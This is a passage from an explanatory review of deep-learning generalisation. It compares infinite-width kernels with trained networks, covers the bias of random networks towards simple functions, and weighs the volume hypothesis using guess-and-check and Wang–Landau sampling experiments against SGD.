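| One finite network, square loss | 47.8 | 56.7 | 80.3 |
| Average of 64 networks, square loss | 58.1 | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| Neural tangent kernel | 58.1 | 66.6 | 77.0 |
| Gaussian process | 58.6 | 66.7 | 78.0 |

Under cross-entropy, the pooled convolutional network is 28.7 percentage points more accurate than the fully connected one. Convolution without pooling provides 9.3 of these points, although some of that gain may come from the extra layers. Pooling provides the other 19.4. Augmentation can largely replace pooling. It raised the accuracy of the network without pooling from 64.3% to 81.8%, close to the 83.7% that the pooled network reached without augmentation. However, the augmented network without pooling no longer fitted all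 its training images. Augmentation raised the pooled network's accuracy to 86.0%. These results help explain why Neyshabur's augmented networks did well without global pooling.

Without pooling, weight sharing has no effect on the predictions of an infinitely wide convolutional network. The 8-point advantage of this kernel over the fully connected one must therefore come from locality and the extra layers. Lee and colleagues shifted the test images and confirmed that wide finite networks hardly use weight sharing either. Accuracy fell as quickly for the wide convolutional network without pooling as for the fully connected one, but much more slowly for a narrower convolutional network trained with weight decay. With one way of scaling the weights, the network without pooling did best at an intermediate width. This is an exception to the usual benefit of width, and it isn't double descent,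 because all the widths tested were overparameterised.

For fully connected networks, fixed kernels were more accurate than a single finite network, and averaging 64 networks closed the gap. The finite networks' disadvantage therefore came mainly from variation between random initialisations. Finite networks may still learn features, but they don't need to do so to reach about 58% accuracy. The Gaussian process doesn't use gradient descent, so that accuracy doesn't depend on a special bias of gradient descent either.

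Fixed kernels are less accurate than finite networks when the network uses pooling. The averaged finite networks beat both kernels by at least 6 points, so some of their accuracy depends on something that disappears at infinite width, most likely the features they learn. Arora and colleagues found a similar gap in networks without batch normalisation, augmentation, weight decay or dropout, where their best pooled network scored 83.8% and their best kernel 77.4%. Without pooling, the kernel was more accurate in networks of up to six layers, but at 21 layers the finite network scored 75.6% and the kernel 64.1%.

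The size of the gap also depends on the preprocessing. When Lee and colleagues partly whitened the images, which evens out how strongly different combinations of pixels vary, the pooled kernels' accuracy rose to about 83%, while a single finite network reached 84.9%. They also tuned a regularisation term for the kernels but not for the finite networks in the table, so the kernels may not have fit the training data perfectly.

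Learned features seem to need enough data to outperform a fixed kernel. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared convolutional kernels with a residual network on small samples of CIFAR-10. With 320 images, the best kernel scored 36.6% and the network 33.2%, but with 1,280 images the network could overtake the kernel.

Even so, most of the difference in accuracy between architectures is already present in the kernels. The Gaussian process is 19 points more accurate with convolution and pooling than with fully connected layers, and in both cases its features are fixed rather than learned from the images.

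### Random weights favour simple functions

The distribution of random functions could explain why fixed features work so well. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studied this distribution in a network small enough for random draws to produce the same function repeatedly. The network has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3×10³⁸) possible functions. The network can express almost all of them.

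If all functions were equally likely, ten billion random draws of the weights would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up very often. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r·ln 2¹²⁸),

which gives the most common one a probability of about 1%. Extrapolated to all functions, the formula spans 39 orders of magnitude.

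The common functions were simple, in the sense that their strings of outputs compress well. Valle Pérez and colleagues relate this to a general upper limit on the probability of a function f,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the length of its shortest description, and a and b depend on the network design. The limit doesn't prove that random networks prefer some functions to others, but if they do, the common ones must be simple.

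The preference for simple functions has to be strong to matter, because complex functions are far more numerous. Roughly 2^K functions need K bits to describe, so if the probability of each fell only as 2^(−K/2), complex functions would still be more likely in total.

This preference can be used to bound the test error. Let P be the probability that random weights fit all m training labels. If training picks perfect fits in proportion to their probability under random weights, then with confidence 1 − δ the expected true error ε satisfies

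−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P with Gaussian processes for 10,000 images, dividing the classes into two groups of five. On MNIST, a convolutional network had a test error of 2.3% and a bound of 13.4%. That bound corresponds to a P of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, far larger than the 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ chance of matching 10,000 labels by flipping coins. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network had an error of 32.0% and a bound of 48.5%, while a fully connected network had an error of 34.1% and a bound of 51.8%. The CIFAR-10 bounds are almost uninformative, since guessing gives 50% error, but they rank the two networks correctly.

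The bound relies on the assumption that the training algorithm samples perfect fits in this way. Valle Pérez and colleagues found supporting evidence in the small network, but call for much more work. They also accept that their account explains most of generalisation, but not the few percentage points that many practical techniques add.

### When the preference for simplicity doesn't suit the task

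If this preference for simple functions causes generalisation, changing it should change test accuracy. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) first showed that the preference depends on the network's design. They drew random weights for small fully connected networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid and measured how rapidly its output varied. ReLU networks almost always produced smooth functions, at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the functions became much more complex as the networks got deeper or their weights got larger. Width made no difference, which fits the finding that extra width rarely causes overfitting. Residual connections and layer normalisation strengthened the preference or made it more stable.

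Teney and colleagues also built a network that is not biased towards any frequency. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and training adjusts their strengths and offsets. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but they found it practically useless for prediction, so gradient descent alone is not enough for good generalisation. According to the minimum-norm theory, this may be because the minimum-norm perfect fit can consist of narrow spikes at the training points if no frequency adds more to the norm than another.

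A bias towards simple functions can also harm generalisation. In one task, the network had to decide whether the sum of several whole numbers left a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M. When M is small, the correct answer alternates more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks generalised for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions once Teney and colleagues multiplied the inputs to each activation by a suitable constant, which made more complex functions more likely. The best constant was larger for the more complex versions.

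In another test, each image showed an MNIST digit next to a coloured band, and during training both the digit and the colour predicted the target. Networks with a strong preference for simple functions relied on the colour. They used the digit more as this preference weakened to an intermediate level, but accuracy on the digit fell again when the preference weakened further.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, by Mingard and colleagues, examined the same preference in random networks. According to the summary of its results in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), a function's probability can fall roughly exponentially with its complexity, and moving the network into a "chaotic" regime weakens the preference and harms generalisation. In this regime, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, which makes complex functions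 more likely.

These experiments are good evidence that architectural bias affects generalisation, but they mostly use small networks and artificial tasks. Teney and colleagues also found that some activation functions failed even when the overall complexity suited the task, so the kind of simplicity matters too. On CIFAR-10, a plain fully connected ReLU network is biased towards simple functions, but this bias is the same if the pixels of every photograph are shuffled in the same way. Convolution adds a bias towards functions that are simple in terms of local patterns.

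The starting weights can still override the architecture's bias towards simple functions. Liu and colleagues lowered the test accuracy of plain SGD by starting it from weights trained on random labels. But Teney and colleagues report that when the architecture favoured simplicity, gradient descent didn't end at a complex function even when it started from one.

### Soft preferences and the case against a special theory

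Wilson argues that preferences like these explain generalisation without any theory specific to neural networks. A "soft inductive bias" allows every function but favours some of them, whereas the classical remedy for overfitting restricts the functions a model can represent. Wilson's example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits simple data mostly with low-order terms, but uses the high-order ones if it has to fit noise.

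By Wilson's standard, convolution is a restriction and β-LASSO is a soft preference for something similar, which may be why the two reached similar accuracy. A network with such a preference can still memorise random labels.

Wilson also explains how a model with many weights can be simple in practice. If λᵢ is the curvature of the loss along direction i in weight space, and α is a small constant, the effective dimensionality is

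Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α).

Effective dimensionality roughly counts the directions that the data determine. With α = 1, ten directions of curvature 100 and a million directions of curvature 0.000001 give an effective dimensionality of about 11. Wilson cites evidence that effective dimensionality falls as models grow. He concedes that it can't be a complete explanation, because curvature changes when the weights are rescaled.

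The argument's main weakness is that it predicts little. The fully connected and convolutional networks that Lee and colleagues trained were both flexible enough to fit the data and biased towards simple functions from the start, yet their test accuracies differ by almost 29 points. Wilson's framework allows for this, since the networks' biases differ, but it doesn't predict which bias suits photographs. Wilson argues that most real data are simple enough for a general bias towards short descriptions to work, which is consistent with the success of neural networks across many tasks but not with the size of this gap.

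Fixed kernels also do not fully explain the accuracy of pooled networks. This is only a partial objection to Wilson's argument, because he agrees that learning features sets deep learning apart from many other methods. He claims that the resulting generalisation obeys known principles, and a compression bound does apply to a network regardless of how it learned its features.

A third objection concerns Wilson's claim that the implicit bias of stochastic training isn't necessary, because perfect fits that generalise occupy far more volume in weight space than those that don't. Pakman and colleagues cite sampling experiments in which random perfect fits did worse than SGD. They also argue that, as a basic explanation, volume is "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a fit generalises depends on the test labels as well as the training data, so the same region of weight space could count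 as good for one task and bad for another. The preference of random networks for simple functions can be defined without test labels. Pakman and colleagues hold that good fits fill most of the region with zero training error only if the architecture already favours the true pattern.

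## Networks found by random sampling instead of gradient descent

Guess-and-check draws all of a network's weights at random, repeating until a draw classifies every training image correctly. Each draw is independent, so optimiser bias cannot affect the result, and any test accuracy above chance must come from the architecture, the distribution of the random weights and the training data.

The volume hypothesis is the claim that most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, so the search method matters little. "Most" is measured by volume, where the volume of a region of weight space is the probability that a random draw lands in it. These volumes are finite because probabilities add up to 1, unlike the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found around the minima of ReLU networks. Guess-and-check keeps only the random draws with zero training error, which gives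 a fair sample of all the weight settings that fit the training data. Comparing its test accuracy with that of gradient descent therefore directly tests the hypothesis.

### Why a random fit can be trusted

Ordinary training breaks the simplest guarantee in learning theory because it chooses the network after seeing the data. Guess-and-check largely restores the guarantee. Imagine writing down a long list of random networks before anyone collects the training data, and then going down the list until one fits. If a random network fits with probability p, this takes about 1/p tries on average, so the result comes from about 1/p candidates that were fixed in advance. Using N = 1/p in the bound for N candidates gives roughly

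true error ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / n

for n training examples and confidence 1 − δ. The number of weights no longer appears.

Suppose p = 10⁻²⁰, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The bound on true error is then (46.1 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 4.9%. The bound is this low because a network with a high true error is very unlikely to classify all 1,000 examples correctly. If its true error is 10%, it classifies 1,000 random examples correctly with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10⁻⁴⁶, so even a list of 10²⁰ such networks almost certainly contains none that do.

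If the labels are coin flips, any given network matches all 1,000 of them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The bound rises to (693 + 3)/1,000, or 70%, which is useless because guessing has an error of 50%. A bound should be useless here, since random labels can't be predicted, so this one passes the random-label test that measures based on the architecture alone failed.

This rough version ignores the possibility that guess-and-check needs unusually many tries. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a precise one. In their main result, p is the probability that a random network agrees with the true labels on essentially all possible inputs, not just the training examples. The error is then below

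(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / n

with confidence 1 − δ, which gives 5.7% in the example. They also prove a bound that uses the probability of fitting the training set itself. It has a few more correction terms and gives about 5.9%.

Bad fits are also a tiny share of all fits. In the same example, with p defined by agreement with the true labels, fits with an error of 20% or more occupy less than about 1.4×10⁻¹¹ of the volume for almost every training set. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that a training method that generalises badly must therefore be strongly biased towards this small region. Starting from weights trained on random labels, as Liu and colleagues did, may create such a bias.

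Valle Pérez and colleagues' bound on test error has nearly the same form, but it assumes that training picks functions that fit the data in proportion to their probability under random weights. Guess-and-check does this by construction, and the experiments test whether SGD does too.

### How large networks come to favour small ones

The bound is useful only if p isn't too small. Buzaglo and colleagues show that p can be fairly large in a network with millions of weights if a much smaller network, which they call the teacher, could have produced the labels. This is because a huge number of the large network's possible weight settings compute the same function as the teacher.

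Take a network with one hidden layer, no biases and a single output that decides between two classes. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The network copies a teacher with k hidden units if k of its own units have the teacher's weights and all its other units have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything. With d inputs and h hidden units, a random network therefore copies the teacher with probability at least

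Q^−(d·k + h).

For example, suppose there are 784 inputs, as in MNIST, and a teacher with four hidden units. If the large network has 1,000 hidden units and each weight takes one of four values, only 4,136 of its 785,000 weights have to be right for it to match the teacher. With 60,000 training examples, the error is below 9.6% with 95% confidence. Counting all settings of the large network would give a bound of over 1,800%. Doubling the large network's width to 2,000 raises the guess-and-check bound only to 11.9%.

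In deeper networks the bound grows faster with width, because the weights from surplus units in one layer to the copied units in the next must also be zero. The bound then depends roughly on the product of the teacher's width and the large network's width. Giving each unit an adjustable scale factor, as batch normalisation does, makes the dependence on width mild again, since setting that factor to zero switches off the whole unit. The theory therefore gives weaker guarantees for deep networks without these scale factors.

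This result depends on a small teacher existing, and nobody knows how small one could be for real images. Buzaglo and colleagues note that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST, so they instead calculate how small the teacher would have to be for the bound to match real performance. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with an error of about 30%, a teacher with an eighth of the channels and about 241,000 two-bit weights would be enough. They can't check whether such a teacher exists, partly because small networks are hard to train.

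The proof relies on restricting weights to a few values, because an exact copy of the teacher has probability zero if the weights are continuous. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solves this for ReLU networks of any depth by allowing approximate copies. The copied weights may vary within a narrow interval, as long as the output hardly changes. Strongly negative biases keep the surplus units switched off, and most of the remaining weights can vary freely. These copies occupy a positive volume of weight space, which is larger if the teacher tolerates errors in its weights.

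If a network of width w and depth d can produce the labels, Madhow and Wang prove that a random fit of width W and depth D has an error of at most about

w·d·W·D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. "Error" here means the share of inputs on which the output is off by more than a set tolerance, though they prove similar results for classification. The large network has about W²·D weights, so the bound replaces one factor of W by the size of the small network.

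The result also covers training sets with wrong labels. Adding narrow spikes to a small network lets it fit m wrong labels while barely changing its output on other inputs, and copies of this extended network provide the necessary volume. The bound becomes W·(w·D + m)·d/n. If a constant share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error cannot fall below roughly W·ε. For a network of width 100 with 1% wrong labels, W·ε is already 1, so the bound is informative only for narrow networks or very few wrong labels.

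Madhow and Wang call guess-and-check the "dumbest possible" learning rule and acknowledge that nobody could use it in practice. Their theorem shows that an architecture alone can be enough for generalisation, but it doesn't show that networks trained with SGD generalise for the same reason.

### Comparing the functions that SGD and sampling find

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared two probabilities for the same function in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* One is the probability that SGD arrives at that function when it reaches zero training error. The other is the function's Bayesian posterior probability, which is its share of all random networks that fit the training data. If the two were equal, SGD would find a function that makes up a tenth of the random fits in about a tenth of its runs.

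The probability of reaching a given function by randomly sampling networks that fit the training data correlated well with the probability of reaching it by SGD, across a range of standard networks and datasets. The same tiny fraction of all possible functions accounted for most of the random fits and most of the SGD results. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* concludes that SGD "is not itself the primary source of inductive bias" and treats differences between optimisers as a smaller effect.

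However, Mingard and colleagues estimated the Bayesian probabilities instead of running guess-and-check on these problems. Their estimates relied on the connection between very wide networks and Gaussian processes, which is exact only at infinite width. A strong correlation also doesn't guarantee equal test accuracy, because SGD and random sampling could favour the same group of functions while SGD picks the best ones more often.

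Later theory suggests that the claim needs qualifying. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's *Almost Bayesian* models the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. It finds that if SGD settles into a stable distribution near where it ends up, that distribution is a Bayesian posterior modified by how easily SGD can reach different weights. Few runs can therefore end in a region that is hard to reach, even if its volume is large.

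### Guess-and-check on a few images

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran guess-and-check on real images, using small networks and training sets of at most a few dozen examples. They reported that the sampled networks generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD, and proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this. They also reported that sampled networks improved with width.

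Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the apparent tie between SGD and guess-and-check to SGD's starting weights. Their main network was LeNet, which has two convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and, in its full version, 43,746 weights. They trained it to tell 0s from 7s using 16 MNIST images, with cross-entropy, batches of two and no weight decay or augmentation. They compared 2,000 networks found by SGD with 2,000 found by guess-and-check, all with zero training error.

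| Method | Starting weights or distribution of draws | Average test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8 |
| SGD | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6 |
| SGD | Standard scale (Kaiming) | 96.3 |

Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large class scores, so the cross-entropy loss and its gradients are already tiny when the network first fits all the images, and SGD practically stops. Kaiming initialisation scales each layer's weights according to its number of inputs, which keeps the scores moderate and lets SGD keep improving the margins. Rescaling a layer doesn't affect guess-and-check, because it doesn't change the predictions of these ReLU networks.

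With the standard starting weights, networks trained by SGD have an error rate of 3.7%. The rate for networks found by guess-and-check is 17.2%, more than four times as high. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis at this training set size. The bound from the finite-class argument can't settle the matter, because it is 88% for 16 images and a p of 1 in 65,536, the chance of matching 16 coin flips.

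Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from 500 networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already had zero training error, but further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. Networks that generalise this well must therefore occupy a small share of the parameter volume that fits the training data, and SGD moves towards them even when it starts from a typical fit.

This result contrasts with Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which plain SGD barely moved away from weights trained on random labels. One possible reason is that the sampled networks still had weights of the standard initial size, so their loss was well above zero and SGD could keep reducing it. Long training on random labels probably produces much larger output scores, and so a loss closer to zero.

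The finding that width helps random sampling depended on how Chiang and colleagues compared networks. They divided each network's scores by the product of its layers' norms and compared networks with a similar normalised loss. But this product changes with width for reasons largely unrelated to the function the network computes. When Peleg and Hein divided the scores instead by an estimate of how quickly they can change with the input, the trend reversed. Peleg and Hein therefore relied on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

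On that measure, width improved SGD but had almost no effect on guess-and-check. The exception was a slight gain for the narrowest LeNets on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as birds and ships. The probability that a random network fits the training set also stayed about the same. The results were similar for a fully connected network and a small residual network, and in a larger test with 128 images of 0s and 7s.

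In these experiments, widening a network helps SGD find good solutions without making them more common. The narrowest network can also represent good solutions, since it generalised much better when SGD trained it on 400 images. With only a few images, SGD finds such solutions in wide networks but not in narrow ones. This supports a suggestion that Neyshabur and colleagues couldn't establish with their own experiments, that width helps through its effect on the optimiser.

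### Counting fits without waiting for a lucky guess

Guess-and-check is impractical beyond small training sets because the chance that random weights fit the data falls quickly as the set grows. Methods from statistical physics can still estimate the volume of weight settings that have a given training and test accuracy. Physicists call the logarithm of this volume its entropy.

An early example is *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Ge Zhang, 2022), which studied a small fully connected network on an artificial dataset of spirals. The most common kind of weight setting with zero training error had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy increased with the network's depth.

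Yang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, applied a related method to larger training sets. They simulated the weights as moving particles and estimated the distribution of test performance at each level of training loss. According to Pakman and colleagues, the most common test performance at low training loss often matched or exceeded that of carefully tuned SGD. This favours the volume hypothesis, although in one example the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

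In follow-up work on other benefits of typical fits, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) found that on modular arithmetic, sampled networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task after memorising new noisy data. Networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, dropped to about 75%. Modular arithmetic is very different from image classification, but the result shows that sampled and trained networks can differ in ways that ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure.

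Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the conflict between Peleg and Hein's results and those of Yang and colleagues. They tested intermediate sizes of 30, 300 and 600 images, drawn from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing photographs. They used plain convolutional networks in which every weight is −1 or 1. The base network has 75,958 weights, or about 127 per image in the largest training set.

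They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which sorts all possible networks into cells by how many training and test images they classify correctly. It estimates the number of networks in each cell as follows.

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and find the cell of the new network.
2. Accept the change if the new cell has a lower estimated count than the old one. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the old cell's estimate divided by the new one's.
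3. Multiply the estimate for the current cell by a factor, which is about 2.7 at the start.
4. Once the walk has visited all the cells about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and continue, until the factor is almost exactly 1.

Cells containing many networks quickly get high estimates, so the walk visits them less often and spends more time in cells containing few, including those where the network fits every training image. When the visits are spread evenly across cells, the estimates are proportional to the true numbers of networks. The most common test accuracy among networks with zero training error is then the accuracy that guess-and-check would typically achieve.

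The table shows the results for the base network, with test accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient training.

| Dataset | Training images | Sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD | Error ratio, full batch | Error ratio, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
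| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. This is true for the base network when the advantage is measured in percentage points. On MNIST, the gap between sampling and full-batch gradient descent falls from 30.2 points to 13.5.

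However, a gap in percentage points can shrink just because both methods improve. If two methods have errors of 40% and 20%, and more data halves both, the gap falls from 20 points to 10, although one method still makes twice as many mistakes. The bound by Buzaglo and colleagues suggests that the gap should shrink in this way. If a random network has some fixed chance of matching the true labels everywhere, the bound on the error of randomly sampled networks shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The gap must then approach zero, even if gradient descent always remains several times more accurate.

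The error ratios are less consistent. On MNIST, the ratio for full-batch gradient descent rises from 1.7 to 2.2, so gradient descent's relative advantage grows with more data. The ratio also rises between 30 and 600 images for the deeper and wider networks that Pakman and colleagues tested. On Fashion-MNIST, it falls for all three networks.

The ratio for SGD falls on both datasets, but the MNIST result is hard to interpret because SGD did worse there than full-batch gradient descent. With 600 images, SGD's accuracy was 81.7% and varied considerably between runs, while full-batch accuracy was 88.5% and very stable. Random sampling may therefore seem successful partly because SGD was poorly tuned.

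For every network and dataset, test accuracy varies less among the random fits as the training set grows. The fits also become more accurate, but these experiments don't establish that they catch up with networks trained by gradient descent. Only the Fashion-MNIST results point consistently in that direction.

"Volume" can also mean local volume, the chance that random weights land in the low-error region around a given trained network, which Scherlis and Belrose (2025) study in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Pakman and colleagues distinguish this from the volume hypothesis, which concerns the test error of all the fits together. A large local volume around a network trained with SGD would show that random draws hit that region relatively often, but not that most fits are equally good, because there may be a great many other regions that SGD never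 visits.

### Conflicting effects of width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the answer can depend on the network's shape. They study matrix factorisation, where guess-and-check draws the factors at random until their product matches the known measurements of a low-rank matrix closely enough.

As the width grows, guess-and-check gets worse until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. In a very wide factorisation, the entries of the product behave like independent random numbers, so fitting three known entries of a 2×2 matrix gives no information about the fourth.

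With Gaussian weights, the advantage of guess-and-check over a draw that ignores the training data shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Gradient descent started from small weights recovers the matrix in some of the same cases, as earlier work had proved for two linear layers. Alexander and colleagues believe theirs is the first proof that gradient descent can generalise better than guess-and-check.

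Greater depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is usually close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. If the true matrix also has rank one, a few entries can determine the rest. For example, if three entries of a 2×2 rank-one matrix are 1, the fourth must also be 1. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a bad fit falls at least as fast as one over the depth.

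In experiments with rank-one 5×5 matrices and 15 measurements, random sampling did worse as width increased and better as depth increased. Gradient descent did well throughout, though somewhat less well with a leaky ReLU activation.

The width theorem probably doesn't carry over to ReLU networks on images. It requires an odd activation function, meaning σ(−a) = −σ(a), and ReLU is not odd. The proof treats each column of the matrix as a network's output for a one-hot input, and different one-hot inputs are orthogonal. With an odd activation, a very wide random network's outputs for orthogonal inputs are independent. With ReLU they have a correlation of 0.32, and the correlation is higher for most pairs of images because the angle between them is smaller. Fitting some images therefore gives information about others, even at infinite width.

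The depth theorem has even stricter conditions. The layers must be linear, the true matrix must have rank one, and the product of the random matrices must be rescaled to a fixed size. The table compares these theorems with the random sampling experiments.

| Source | Task | Effect of more width on sampling | Effect of more depth on sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Pairs of image classes | Better at equal normalised loss | – |
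| Peleg and Hein | Pairs of image classes | Almost none | Worse |
| Zhang | Spirals | – | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten image classes | Mostly slightly better | Mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | Low-rank matrices | Worse, down to chance | Better |

The papers disagree most clearly about depth. Peleg and Hein found that deeper networks always generalised worse than shallower ones under guess-and-check, and about as well or worse under SGD. They attribute the decline to the architecture because it affected both methods, but they don't claim that depth is harmful when there is more data. Alexander and colleagues suggest that other factors may have influenced the result.

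Peleg and Hein reduced depth by repeatedly removing the largest layer, which shrank their MNIST networks from 4,753 weights to 198. Their comparison of depths therefore also changes the number of weights and the shape of the network.

Random networks that predict the same class for almost every image may be another factor. Such a network can't fit a training set with equal numbers of images from both classes. Peleg and Hein found that deeper networks were less likely to fit the data and took this as a sign that they produce more complex functions. But they note that random networks can be biased towards constant predictions, which would also make them less likely to fit the data. This second explanation is more consistent with Teney and colleagues' finding that random ReLU networks are smooth at every depth.

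The results can also differ because the tasks do. In matrix factorisation, depth strengthens a preference for low rank, which helps because the true matrix has the lowest possible rank. The preference created by extra layers may not help distinguish a 3 from a 5, so a general rule about depth is unlikely to hold for every task.

### Why the experiments stop short of CIFAR-10

Guess-and-check can't handle the full dataset because the number of guesses grows roughly exponentially with the number of images. Peleg and Hein usually used no more than 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. Valle Pérez and colleagues' estimate for 10,000 MNIST images sorted into two classes implies about 10⁶²⁰ guesses. Their bound for the same number of CIFAR-10 images implies roughly 10²⁹⁰⁰. The full CIFAR-10 training set has five times as many images and ten classes.

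The Wang–Landau method works for much rarer fits but is still slow. The longest run by Pakman and colleagues, with 600 MNIST images, took 645 hours and almost a billion steps for each of several parallel walks. Each step requires testing the network on all the training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has 83 times as many training images as that run used, and a network that can fit them needs more weights, which also lengthens the walk. Real-valued weights would complicate the method further.

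The closest available substitute for guess-and-check is the Gaussian process, which Lee and colleagues applied to all of CIFAR-10. It was more accurate than a single trained network for the fully connected design, but less accurate for the convolutional design with pooling. Its predictions average over all the random functions that fit the data, while guess-and-check returns only one. A single random fit would probably be less accurate than the average, but nobody has measured by how much for finite networks on the full dataset.
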